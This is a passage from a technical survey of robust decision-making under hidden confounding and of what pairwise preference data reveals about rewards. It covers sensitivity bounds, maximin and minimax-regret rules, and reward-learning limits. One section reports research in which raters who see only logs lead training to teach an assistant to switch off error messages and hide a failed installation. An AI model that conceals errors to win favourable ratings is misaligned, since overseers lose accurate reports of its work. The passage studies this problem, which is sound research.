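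The calibration therefore did not determine who should be trained. The choice of decision rule mattered more, and people affected by the policy might reasonably disagree about which rule to use. When Jin and colleagues added the option of letting applicants decide for themselves, the maximin policy left the decision to 98.5% of them at Λ = 1.5. That seems a sensible default when applicants know relevant things about their circumstances that are missing from the records.

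### When an offer does not determine treatment

Park, Lu and Yang (2026) study a different hidden factor in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*. In Oregon, a lottery gave some households the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Park and colleagues ask how this chance affected compliers, the people who would enrol only if selected. The data do not show which of the selected people who enrolled were compliers and which would have enrolled anyway.

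The usual solution is to assume principal ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded details, compliers have the same average outcome as the others in their observed group. This assumption could fail if unrecorded barriers to care affect both enrolment and mental health. Park and colleagues instead limit how much the odds of being a complier can vary with the outcome.

The data identify the share of compliers, which keeps the bounds informative even without a limit. If half of a group are compliers and outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the compliers' average must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the averages of the lower and upper halves. A limit of 5 narrows this range to between 0.33 and 0.67. With the same limit, using only the group's average and range would give 0.17 to 0.83, so ignoring the rest of the distribution can make a policy needlessly cautious.

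Park and colleagues then learn maximin policies. In the Oregon data, the effect on compliers could be zero under even modest departures from principal ignorability. Under larger departures, maximin favoured offering access to everyone, provided that access had no cost and places were unlimited. Greater uncertainty can therefore lead maximin to intervene more, because maximin compares worst-case outcomes without favouring inaction. A rule based on gain over "no offer" that was free to choose any policy would never intervene more because uncertainty had grown.

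### Improving a rule that never varied

All the methods above need every action to have some chance of being taken in every kind of case. Many public rules are deterministic, so the log never shows what a different decision would have led to. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study such a rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk score helps judges decide whether to release people before trial. The score adds points for factors such as a pending charge or a prior violent conviction. The rule flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of new violent crime. Nobody with three points gets the flag, so estimating the effect of flagging them by inverse propensity weighting would require dividing by zero.

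A confounding limit does not help with this failure of coverage. Ben-Michael and colleagues restrict how outcomes may vary with the risk factors, find every model that satisfies the restrictions and fits the data, and choose the policy with the best worst case over those models. If the restrictions hold, this method can limit the probability that the new policy is worse than the existing one.

Their data came from an experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the score. Of its 1,891 cases, only 109 led to a new violent offence. When they gave such an offence a low enough weight, they could safely classify some people as lower risk. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing flag. For the separate recommendation between cash bail and release on a signature, the data were too noisy to justify any change. The method therefore kept the existing rule partly because the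 evidence was thin, which is uncomfortable when the people the rule affects are presumed innocent.

### How the guarantee can mislead

If the confounding limit Λ is set too low, a company can adopt a worse policy while believing it has proof of an improvement. Suppose the sorted-routing world of the original support log is the true one, so that B is 15 points worse than A. The bounds allow for this world only if Λ is at least 4.5. At Λ = 1.5, they put B at least 6.5 points ahead of A, so the company would replace a baseline of A with B.

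If the limit is too high, the method returns the baseline. This avoids any harm from changing the policy, but the company may miss a real benefit, as in the hormone study when the therapy was mostly good. A developer who always gets the baseline back may also be tempted to lower the limit until the method returns a different policy.

A harmful baseline is a problem even when the limit is correct. Suppose the company already sends every case to the assistant. At Λ = 4.5, B's lead over A could be anywhere from −29 to 48.8 points, so the rule keeps B, and under sorted routing the company continues to lose 15 points. The guarantee still holds, because the learned policy is no worse than the baseline. If Kallus and Zhou had taken "treat everyone" as their baseline because doctors were already prescribing hormones, their rule would also have required proof of harm before withdrawing the hormones.

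One simple check is to run the method with several baselines. In the two-product example, the method assigns the first product to B under all of them, so the log and the limit are enough to justify that choice. For the second product, it follows whichever baseline the company names. The company should defend that second choice on other grounds or run a small experiment before deploying the policy.

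## Hidden confounding over many steps

So far each support case has involved one decision, but a real conversation has several turns, and staff can act on unrecorded impressions at each one. Suppose staff watch each conversation and, at every turn, either let the assistant continue or hand the case to a person. The company wants to know what share of cases the assistant would solve if it always continued. In the log, staff let it continue half the time at each turn, and it solved 70% of the cases it carried to the end.

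### How the limits multiply

Over several turns, inverse propensity weighting multiplies together one weight per turn. With a recorded propensity of 0.5, each turn contributes a factor of 2. Under the marginal sensitivity model with Λ = 2, the correct factor could be anything from 1.5 to 3. If the limit applies separately at each turn, these bounds multiply too, so after three turns the correct weight lies between 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and 3³ = 27.

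| Turns | Recorded weight | Allowed weights at Λ = 2 | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 55–77.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 to 9 | 39–83% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 to 27 | 30–87% |
| 5 | 32 | 7.6 to 243 | 17–93% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 to 59,049 | 4–98% |

The ranges in the last column come from giving the failed cases as much weight as the limits allow, then as little, while keeping the average weight correct. These ranges are valid but may be wider than the sharp bounds, because the calculation checks only the total weight, not the weight at each turn. Even with a lower limit of Λ = 1.5, the range is 11–95% over ten turns, compared with 62.5–75% for a single decision.

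Bias from hidden confounding can build up over many steps. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the assistant would solve every easy case and no hard one, so its true success rate is 50%. At each turn, staff let it continue with probability 2/3 on easy cases and 1/3 on hard ones. Among conversations that it carries through one turn, easy cases outnumber hard ones by 2 to 1, and the logged success rate is 67%. After two turns the ratio is 4 to 1 and the logged rate is 80%. After three it is 8 to 1 and the logged rate is 89%. The bias grows because staff apply the same preference at each turn to cases they have already filtered.

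### When only one decision is confounded

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) also gives an example in which the bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions. It then covers a more favourable case, in which hidden factors influence only one decision in the sequence. This could happen at the support company if a person used their own judgement to decide whether the assistant should start a conversation, and software then followed written rules that used only logged information. The company would know the weights for the later turns, so at Λ = 2 the range would stay at 55–77.5% however long the conversation lasted.

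Under this assumption, a conclusion can still hold despite some confounding. Namkoong and colleagues illustrated this with simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children. The method used to calculate the bounds also matters, because with looser bounds an analyst can certify a conclusion only over a smaller range of confounding.

Both studies used simulated patients, so they cannot show that real doctors act on hidden information only once. A doctor who notices on the first day that a patient looks frail will probably still consider it on the third day.

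### Hidden factors without memory

A different restriction allows confounding at every step but limits how hidden factors carry over from one step to the next. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this restriction to bound a policy's long-run average reward. They warn that if hidden factors could change over time in response to past actions, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative".

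Their method looks for w(s), the ratio of how often the new policy would visit state s to how often the logging policy visited it. They assume that this ratio does not depend on the hidden factor u. If e* is the true propensity of the logged action, w must satisfy

w(s′) = E[π(a|s) · w(s) / e*(a|s, u) | the next state is s′],

where the average runs over logged transitions that end in s′. The equation says that the new policy must arrive in each state as often as it is there. With known propensities, it would determine w up to scale, and weighting the logged rewards by w would give the policy's value. A confounding limit allows many propensities and therefore many possible w. The lowest and highest resulting values are sharp bounds.

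Computing the bounds is difficult. A linear program can check whether one candidate w is possible, but the search for the extremes can get stuck, and an exact version grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou therefore use an approximate search. If such a search stops before it reaches the true extreme, the interval will be too narrow, which is more dangerous for a cautious system than an interval that is too wide.

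Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, make the problem easier to solve by assuming that, given the current recorded state, the hidden factor is independent of everything that happened before. A customer's passing irritation might satisfy this assumption. The difficulty of a case lasts for the whole conversation, so it would violate the assumption unless the recorded state captured it.

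Kallus and Zhou count a fixed trait of each person as a memoryless confounder, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou generally do not. Their stricter definition seems safer. In the example of easy and hard cases, the bias keeps growing because the hidden factor never changes.

If hidden factors are memoryless in the stricter sense, the worst case can be worked out backwards, one step at a time. Let an outcome be the reward plus the value of the next state, and let e be the recorded propensity. The lowest possible value of an action is

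α · (average outcome) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes), where α = e + (1 − e)/Λ.

At e = 0.5 and Λ = 2, this is three quarters of the average plus one quarter of the average over the worst third. Suppose the assistant asks a question on its first turn, after which two thirds of cases become clear and the rest stay unclear. On its second turn it attempts a repair, which in the log solves 90% of clear cases and 30% of unclear ones, or 70% overall.

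1. For clear cases, the worst third contains all the failures and averages 70%. The lowest success rate is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85%.
2. For unclear cases, the worst third consists entirely of failures. The lowest rate is 0.75 × 30 = 22.5%.
3. For the question, the average of these two values is 64.2%, and the worst third of next states are the unclear cases, at 22.5%. The lowest rate is 0.75 × 64.2 + 0.25 × 22.5 = 53.8%.

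The same steps with the best third give an upper bound of 80.6%. Multiplying the weights over two turns gave a range of 39–83%, so most of the improvement is in the lower bound, which is the one a cautious system uses.

Fitted-Q iteration applies this backward calculation to large problems by estimating the values at each step with regression. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's robust version also estimates the cut-off for the worst outcomes, and adds a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in that cut-off. In a four-step simulation at Λ = 5.25, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated value from 11 to 0.56. With more than two actions, the bounds are still valid but may not be sharp.

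### Testing for memory

The log contains some evidence about whether hidden factors are memoryless, as this approach assumes. If a hidden factor persists, earlier states and actions carry information about it, so they help predict what happens next even when the current state is known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under regularity conditions, hidden factors are memoryless exactly when earlier recorded states and actions do not improve predictions made from the current state. One condition rules out dependences that happen to cancel out in the log.

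An analyst can add earlier states to the current one until further history stops improving predictions. But fewer records match each longer history, and coverage can fall exponentially with the number of steps added. With too few records, a test may also miss an improvement. If persistent traits such as patients' socioeconomic status are the main concern and the test finds that earlier states improve predictions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method. They recommend better measurement or models that represent the hidden state.

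The number of steps still matters when the assumption holds. In a simple linear model, they find that the loss from robustness grows at most linearly with the number of steps if the effects of each state fade over time, but can grow exponentially if those effects amplify. The loss grows only with the logarithm of Λ, at a rate that does not depend on the number of steps. This suggests that an analyst should worry as much about how errors spread through a system as about the exact value of Λ.

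In the simulated clinic, the robust method has a real but modest benefit. Over five steps, always choosing a moderate treatment has a value of 0, and always choosing an aggressive one has a value of −2.5. The logged doctors used the aggressive treatment more when a hidden factor made it work, so ordinary fitted-Q iteration learned to choose it and scored −2.34. The robust version scored −2.01 when Λ was 2, which is close to the true limit, and −1.82 when Λ was 4. The hidden factor persisted from step to step, which violated the assumption, and adding one earlier state to the record raised the score at Λ = 4 to −1.57. That is better than the ordinary method but still much worse than always choosing the moderate treatment.

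Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. Including two earlier states improved predictions, but adding a third and fourth did not. Leaving out recorded variables one at a time suggested limits of about 1.4 to 2.5. As Λ rose, the learned policy moved from fluids towards vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They consider this consistent with clinical research on the risks of too much fluid, but the records cannot show whether patients would have done better under the learned policy.

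### The causal Bellman equation

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets no limit on how strongly hidden factors affected the logged actions. It extends the no-assumption bounds to sequences with a causal Bellman equation, which gives a lower bound on the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = P(a|s) · [r̄(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)] + (1 − P(a|s)) · [r_min + γ · min V(s′)].

P(a|s) is the recorded propensity, r̄ is the logged average reward, and V(s) is the highest Q in state s. The first term covers the share of cases in which the logging policy took action a. The log contains the reward and next state for these cases, so the calculation is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second term covers the cases in which the logging policy took a different action. The log does not show what would have happened under action a, so the equation assigns these cases the lowest possible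 reward and the worst possible next state.

With one step, this is the earlier bound for the assistant, 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 0 = 30%. In the two-turn example, the lower bounds for the repair are 0.5 × 90% = 45% on clear cases and 0.5 × 30% = 15% on unclear ones. For the question, the next-state bounds average 35% in the half of cases where the log shows it being asked. The other half are assigned the worst next state, whose bound is 15%, so the overall bound is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 15% = 25%. The corresponding figure was 70% in the log, and the guaranteed value under a limit of Λ = 2 was 53.8%.

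The equation allows confounding of any strength but assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. Without that assumption, the action taken at one step would give information about the hidden factor at the next.

The deep version, Causal-DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the lower bounds. For each observed transition, it updates the estimate for every action. The action taken gets the usual target, the reward plus the value of the next state. Each other action gets the lowest reward plus the value of the worst state in a random sample.

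The researchers tested it on twelve Atari games. A skilled demonstrator saw the full screen while playing, but parts of the screen were masked for the learner. In Pong, for example, the learner could not see the opponent or the score. The demonstrator often hit the ball to the centre when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the data than they were. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

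Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A standard network trained on the demonstrator's data scored 0.10, a version with memory 0.09, and one that learned by playing the masked games 0.13. In Pong, Causal-DQN scored 21.0 points, against about −20 to −21 for the other three. It beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, perhaps because the masks removed distracting details.

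The differences are large, but the causal bound may not explain all of them. The learner received new data from the demonstrator throughout training instead of learning from a fixed log. The masked parts of a game also persist from frame to frame (an opponent stays near its previous position, for example), which violates the assumption behind the equation. And the main comparison included neither an imitation learner nor one with a pessimism penalty. The causal equation lowers the value of actions that the demonstrator rarely took, much as conservative Q-learning does, and staying close to a skilled player is often a good strategy even without confounding. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator, which suggests that it did more than imitate, but a comparison with conservative Q-learning would better test whether the causal bound explains the gains.

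### Turning disagreement between worlds into a penalty

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, combine ideas from partial identification and pessimism. They consider a hidden factor that stays fixed throughout a sequence, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The memoryless methods have the most trouble with this kind of factor.

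They define a compatible world as a full description of the hidden factor, the logging policy and the environment that would produce the same distribution of logged data. The random-routing and sorted-routing worlds are compatible in this sense. The method trains several neural models with different structures and starting assumptions to fit the log, then uses each one to estimate the value of the policy being learned. The variance of these estimates between worlds is the "delphic" uncertainty. It is separate from the randomness of outcomes and from uncertainty due to limited data, and it remains when the log is unlimited. The learner subtracts a multiple of it from its usual target:

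new target = usual target − λ · (variance between worlds).

In the support example, B's success rate is 75% in one world and 54% in the other, while A's is 55% and 69%, respectively. With equal weight on the two worlds, the variance is 0.0110 for B and 0.0049 for A. The usual target comes from the log, where B leads by 0.20, so the variance penalty changes the choice to A only if λ is above about 33. The log and the two worlds provide no basis for choosing between a λ of 10, which would keep B, and a λ of 50, which would select A.

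The variance also depends on which worlds the training happens to find. If nine of ten models resembled random routing, B's variance would fall to 0.0040, although the evidence would be the same. Sharp bounds would not change, because they depend only on the most extreme compatible worlds. Covering every compatible world is impractical, so Pace and colleagues use a small set of trained models, and their penalty therefore does not guarantee a lower bound.

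Their experiments are nevertheless encouraging. They used the records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, hid up to 14 variables from the learners, and then restored those variables to estimate how well each policy would have done. The table shows some of the scores, which have margins of error of about one point.

| Hidden variables | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With the delphic penalty |
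|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The delphic learner was conservative Q-learning with the extra penalty, so the comparison isolates the effect of accounting for confounding better than the Atari experiments do. The penalty made little difference when confounding was weak and helped when it was strong. Six clinicians compared the policies' recommendations without knowing their source, and their judgments further supported these results. However, the scores account only for the variables that the researchers hid, so anything that doctors saw but never recorded could still bias the scores.

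### Why these methods use maximin

Robust fitted-Q iteration and Causal-DQN are maximin methods because they choose the policy with the highest lower bound. The delphic penalty takes a similar approach. Methods for sequences rarely use minimax regret, although it limited losses better on the support log.

The reason is largely mathematical. When the possible outcomes of one state and action do not restrict those of another, the worst case for a whole sequence consists of the worst case at each step. A learner can then find the worst-case value of the last step, treat it as known, and work backward. This method does not work for regret, because regret compares a policy with the best plan for the same world, and that plan may have made a different choice several steps earlier.

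A two-turn example shows the problem. The company can first either hand a case to a person, which solves 60% of cases, or let the assistant ask a question. After the question, it can either hand the case to a person, which now solves only 50% because customers have lost patience, or let the assistant attempt a repair. The company cannot tell from the log whether the repair solves 90% of cases or 10%.

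If the company applies minimax regret by working backwards, it starts at the second turn, where a handover solves 50% of cases and a repair solves either 90% or 10%. It splits the cases equally between the two, so continuing past the first turn solves either 70% or 30%. Its best response at the first turn is to hand over a quarter of cases, and the largest regret of the complete plan is 22.5 points. If the company instead considers the whole plan from the start, it never uses the late handover, because an immediate one always solves more cases. It hands over 62.5% of cases at once and attempts a repair on the rest, which reduces the largest regret to 18.75 points. Under maximin, the company hands over every case immediately with either method.

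Minimizing the maximum regret across all possible worlds quickly becomes impractical. If a problem has 20 combinations of state and action, and the log leaves two extreme possibilities for each, there are more than a million possible worlds, each with its own best policy. The maximin calculation avoids this by handling the 20 combinations separately. A developer with a short list of policies and a few fitted worlds could still calculate every regret and pick the policy with the smallest maximum, but the guarantee would cover only those policies and worlds.

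### What bounds add if the rule is still maximin

The decision rule therefore gives these methods little advantage over pessimism penalties. They can reject a policy because of a world in which every policy does badly, which is also maximin's main weakness. Their advantage is in how they decide how much to subtract.

With a million logged conversations, a penalty for finite data would barely change the assistant's 70%, but the robust bound would stay at 53.8%. Bruns-Smith and Zhou likewise distinguish the usual pessimism, which depends on statistical uncertainty, from their adjustment, which depends on a limit that the analyst specifies. A developer could tune a penalty to be equally large, but the robust calculation also determines how much to subtract from each action. It subtracts most from actions that the logging policy seldom took and from those whose outcomes vary most. The analyst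 can defend the limit by describing how people made the logged decisions.

Upper bounds are also useful if the system can later experiment. Online learners often favour actions that might turn out to be good, and a valid upper bound from the log can rule some of these out. After 250 trials in a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, a learner with such bounds had less than half the cumulative regret of one that started without the log. A learner that treated the confounded log as unconfounded had more than ten times as much regret as the one without the log. A penalised estimate gives no upper bound, so it cannot rule out actions like this.

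These benefits depend on assumptions about hidden factors that the company has to justify. If those factors persist and influence every turn, a valid lower bound on a policy's value over a long conversation may be close to zero, and maximin then chooses between policies based on remote possibilities. A tuned penalty would still produce a policy that looks reasonable, but without evidence that it was safe.

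### Routes back to a single answer

Extra information can sometimes identify a policy's value exactly. One source is a proxy, a recorded trace of the hidden factor. For example, the length of a customer's first message might be a proxy for the case's difficulty. Another source is a mediator, a recorded step through which an action has its whole effect. If the assistant's advice could help only by changing which settings the customer altered, a log of those settings might let the company separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case. An instrument can also identify the value under further assumptions.

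Bruns-Smith and Zhou caution that proxies must carry enough information about the hidden factor, which cannot be checked from the data, and that estimation with them is statistically difficult. Methods that use a mediator fail if the hidden factor affects the mediator directly, for instance if customers with easy problems are also better at changing settings. Where such assumptions are credible, pessimism can be used for its original purpose, handling finite data, as in the 2026 work of Liao and colleagues on transferring policies between populations.

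## What comparisons reveal about human preferences

The support log records whether each case was solved, so the reward was known. For tasks without such a record, developers usually rely on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls the standard approach. But even if every user answered every comparison, the answers might not determine the reward.

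### What the Bradley–Terry model identifies

An analyst who knows the probability p that a person prefers reply A to reply B can run the Bradley–Terry formula backwards to get the gap between their scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference for one option over another means a reward gap of 0.41, and a 90% preference means a gap of 2.20. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) apply a theorem by Skalse and colleagues to whole sequences of events. If people follow the model when comparing these sequences, their choice probabilities determine every sequence's return, up to a single constant added to all of them. This constant does not change which policy is best, so unlimited comparisons identify the best policy.

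This result holds only if comparisons link all the alternatives, because scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons (*ResponseRank*, 2025). If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data can't be used to rank a poem against a recipe.

People also judge whole sequences, so their choices may not reveal the reward for each step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers people who compare excerpts of equal length. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both excerpts' totals equally, so no choice changes. But if a support assistant should lose 1 point for each turn it makes a customer sit through, the same shift makes it gain 1 point per turn, and the policy that earns the most reward is then to prolong the conversation.

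The gaps also depend on the assumed shape of the noise in people's choices. Suppose people prefer a new reply to the usual one 60% of the time, and the usual one to a bad reply 99% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, which assumes logistic noise, the second gap is 11.3 times the first. If the noise is normally distributed, it is 9.2 times the first. A system that gives the new reply ten times for every bad one is worse than the usual reply under the first assumption and better under the second. Telling the assumptions apart by comparing the new reply directly with the bad one would take thousands of comparisons, because they predict that people prefer the new reply 99.3% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compared Bradley–Terry estimates in simulations with those of a method that doesn't assume a shape for the noise.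 The Bradley–Terry estimates were more biased whenever the noise was not logistic, and mostly less biased when it was.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops more of the model. It lets people attend more closely to some comparisons than others and lean towards one reply by default, so that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (r(A) − r(B)) + η,

where β measures attention and η the default leaning. Any reward at all can then fit the data. A 60% preference for A could mean that A is better by 0.41, or that A is worse by 1 and people lean towards it by 1.41, perhaps because it is longer. More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, and neither can a larger reward model.

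### Order without strength

The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it, so it needs people to be inconsistent. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some other amount. On average, the risky action is better by 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and worse by 0.5 if it is worth 9. In both cases, people who compare outcomes without error prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so their choices never show which action is best.

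Noise in people's choices identifies the difference in theory, but may not help much in practice. Under Bradley–Terry with these values, people would mistakenly choose the safe result over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the win is worth 9 and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Few datasets repeat one comparison often enough to distinguish these rates.

It can help more to ask people to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself, before its outcome is known, because their choice shows whether the win is worth more than 10. Knox and colleagues propose a related model, in which people judge how good the decisions in an excerpt were instead of adding up its rewards. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the best policies even without noise. In a delivery game played on a grid, this model also predicted real people's choices better than the usual one.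 It assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand well.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study raters who judge a system by incomplete evidence. In one example, an assistant is supposed to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. It can run the CUDA installation normally, skip it, or run it with error messages switched off. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors. A rater who rarely suspects hidden errors will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and ordinary training then teaches the assistant to hide errors.

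This is partly a mistake in the model, because ordinary training assumes the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer could learn by modelling the rater's beliefs correctly. Let G be the true return of each sequence, and let G′ be a change to G that some change in the reward could produce. If G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs after every possible log, the rater makes the same choices under G and G + G′. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices identify the return except for such changes and an added constant.

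In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two versions, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Limits on the possible values would put bounds on the value of each version, but the bounds are looser for a version the rater thinks is less likely. Suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, a visible failure is worth 0, and a successful log is worth 0.9 on average. If the rater thinks half of such logs came from runs with errors switched off, each version is worth between 0.8 and 1. If the rater thinks only a tenth did, a success with errors switched off could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

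Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters in four small cases, two of them versions of this example. Training that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three cases, while ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not fully identify the return in that case either. The method also requires the developer to know what raters believe, which is hard to establish outside a simulation.

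### Users who disagree

Reward models usually pool the answers of many people. Suppose that 60% of users prefer reply A, the rest prefer reply B, and the strength of each user's preference lies between 0 and 1. A's average advantage is lowest, at 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4, if its supporters barely care and B's supporters care as much as possible. In the opposite case it is 0.6. The votes therefore don't show which reply is better on average.

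A fitted reward model puts A ahead by 0.41. A system that maximises this score always gives A, which could lose 0.4 per case. Under the minimax-regret formula, the system gives A in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60% of cases, and the largest regret is 0.24 per case.

| Users who prefer A | A's average advantage | Largest regret if always A | Largest regret with minimax-regret split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
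| 60% | −0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 75% | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A's share always equals its share of the votes, as if the system picked a user at random and followed that person's preference. The split helps most when the vote is close and hardly at all when it is lopsided. The problem arises when one policy has to serve everybody. If the system knows what each user prefers and the replies are private, it should give each user the reply they prefer.

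Noise in each user's answers narrows the range, because people with weak preferences answer less consistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives every user a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which a user who prefers an option by d chooses it with probability σ(βd). If β is 5, a 60% vote for A puts its average advantage between −0.05 and 0.37. The lower end would occur if about 70% of users preferred A by 0.35 and the rest preferred B by 1. Given this range, the minimax-regret policy would choose A in 88% of cases, and its largest regret would be below 0.05. β plays much the same role as the confounding limit Λ. It measures how consistent individual users are, but one anonymous answer per user is not enough to determine it.

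Even when β is known, comparisons may not show which reply has the higher average value. At β = 5, suppose 20% of users get a value of 1 from A and nothing from B, while 80% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. Each reply wins about half the comparisons, so swapping the two would produce essentially the same data, yet A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that, when there are many possible replies, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average value at β = 5. The guarantee gets worse as users become more consistent. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) shows that preference data may not identify a model that achieves even a fixed fraction of the best value.

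Training a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the most common such method ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each reply wins. Collecting many answers from each user would help more, because the analyst could then estimate each person's preferences separately.

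### Feedback as constraints on the reward

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies the logic of identified sets to rewards by treating each piece of feedback as a constraint. If a person prefers one sequence to another, the true reward must give the first at least as high a return as the second. If an expert demonstrates a task with a return at most t below the best possible, that bound must hold under the true reward. The feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints.

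The developer then states what the reward is for, and defines a loss L(r, x) for making choice x when the true reward is r. The robust choice solves

min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x).

If the purpose is to choose a policy, the loss is the policy's regret and this is the minimax-regret rule. With the 60% vote, a developer who has to choose replies should give A 60% of the time. A developer who instead has to estimate A's average advantage should answer 0.1, the middle of the range, and report that the error could be as large as 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods instead treat an arbitrary reward from the feasible set as the true one, without estimating the possible loss.

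Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the second kind of purpose. It estimates how much better one policy is than another from demonstrations and from comparisons of sequences or policies:

1. Estimate from data how often each policy visits each situation.
2. Search the feasible set for the reward that makes the first policy's advantage smallest, and call that advantage m.
3. Search again for the reward that makes it largest, and call that M.
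4. Report the midpoint (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

Both searches are convex problems, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem if some reward satisfies every constraint with a margin.

One example of Rob-ReL uses an imaginary user, Alice, who assigns values to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. After she gave six pieces of feedback, the feasible values for this preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, the midpoint of that range, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

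Any midpoint would halve the error, so this is not strong evidence for the algorithm. The width of the range is more informative. After six answers, the range was still too wide to establish even which policy Alice prefers. A developer who had to act on these answers using minimax regret would steer right 62% of the time, which would limit the regret to 0.39, compared with 0.62 for always steering right.

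The constraints must also suit the feedback. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the developer treats each answer as a constraint on one shared reward, only rewards that value A and B equally remain. A single mistaken answer can also exclude the true reward. When answers are pooled or noisy, the constraints should apply to the distribution of preferences, as in the calculation above. Rob-ReL does not do this, and Lazzati and Metelli name the method's narrow scope as its main limitation.

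### Finding the questions that matter

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already applied minimax regret to sequences of decisions with uncertain rewards. They assume that the effects of actions are known but each reward is known only to lie within a range. Their method first finds the policy that minimizes the maximum regret over a short list of possible reward functions. It then finds the feasible reward function that gives this policy the most regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until no feasible reward function gives the policy more regret than those already listed. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, but an approximation had an average error well under 10%.

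The calculation also shows which questions are worth asking. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", and the answer matters only if the chosen policy or its best rival would take that action in that state. Regan and Boutilier therefore multiply the width of each reward's range by how often either policy takes the action, and ask about the reward with the largest product. They set b at the midpoint of that reward's range, so either answer halves the range.

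In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this approach found a provably best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, it required questions about only 12% of the state–action pairs, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions. After the first few rounds, it also produced better worst-case values than maximin because the answers were more useful.

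The simulated users always answered correctly, but people find numerical questions like these difficult. Regan and Boutilier suggest recasting them as choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Language models are harder because nobody can list a separate reward for every possible reply. Still, developers choose which comparisons to collect, and a set of feasible rewards gives them a reason to prefer those that could change the policy.

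### Pessimistic rewards, ensembles and penalties

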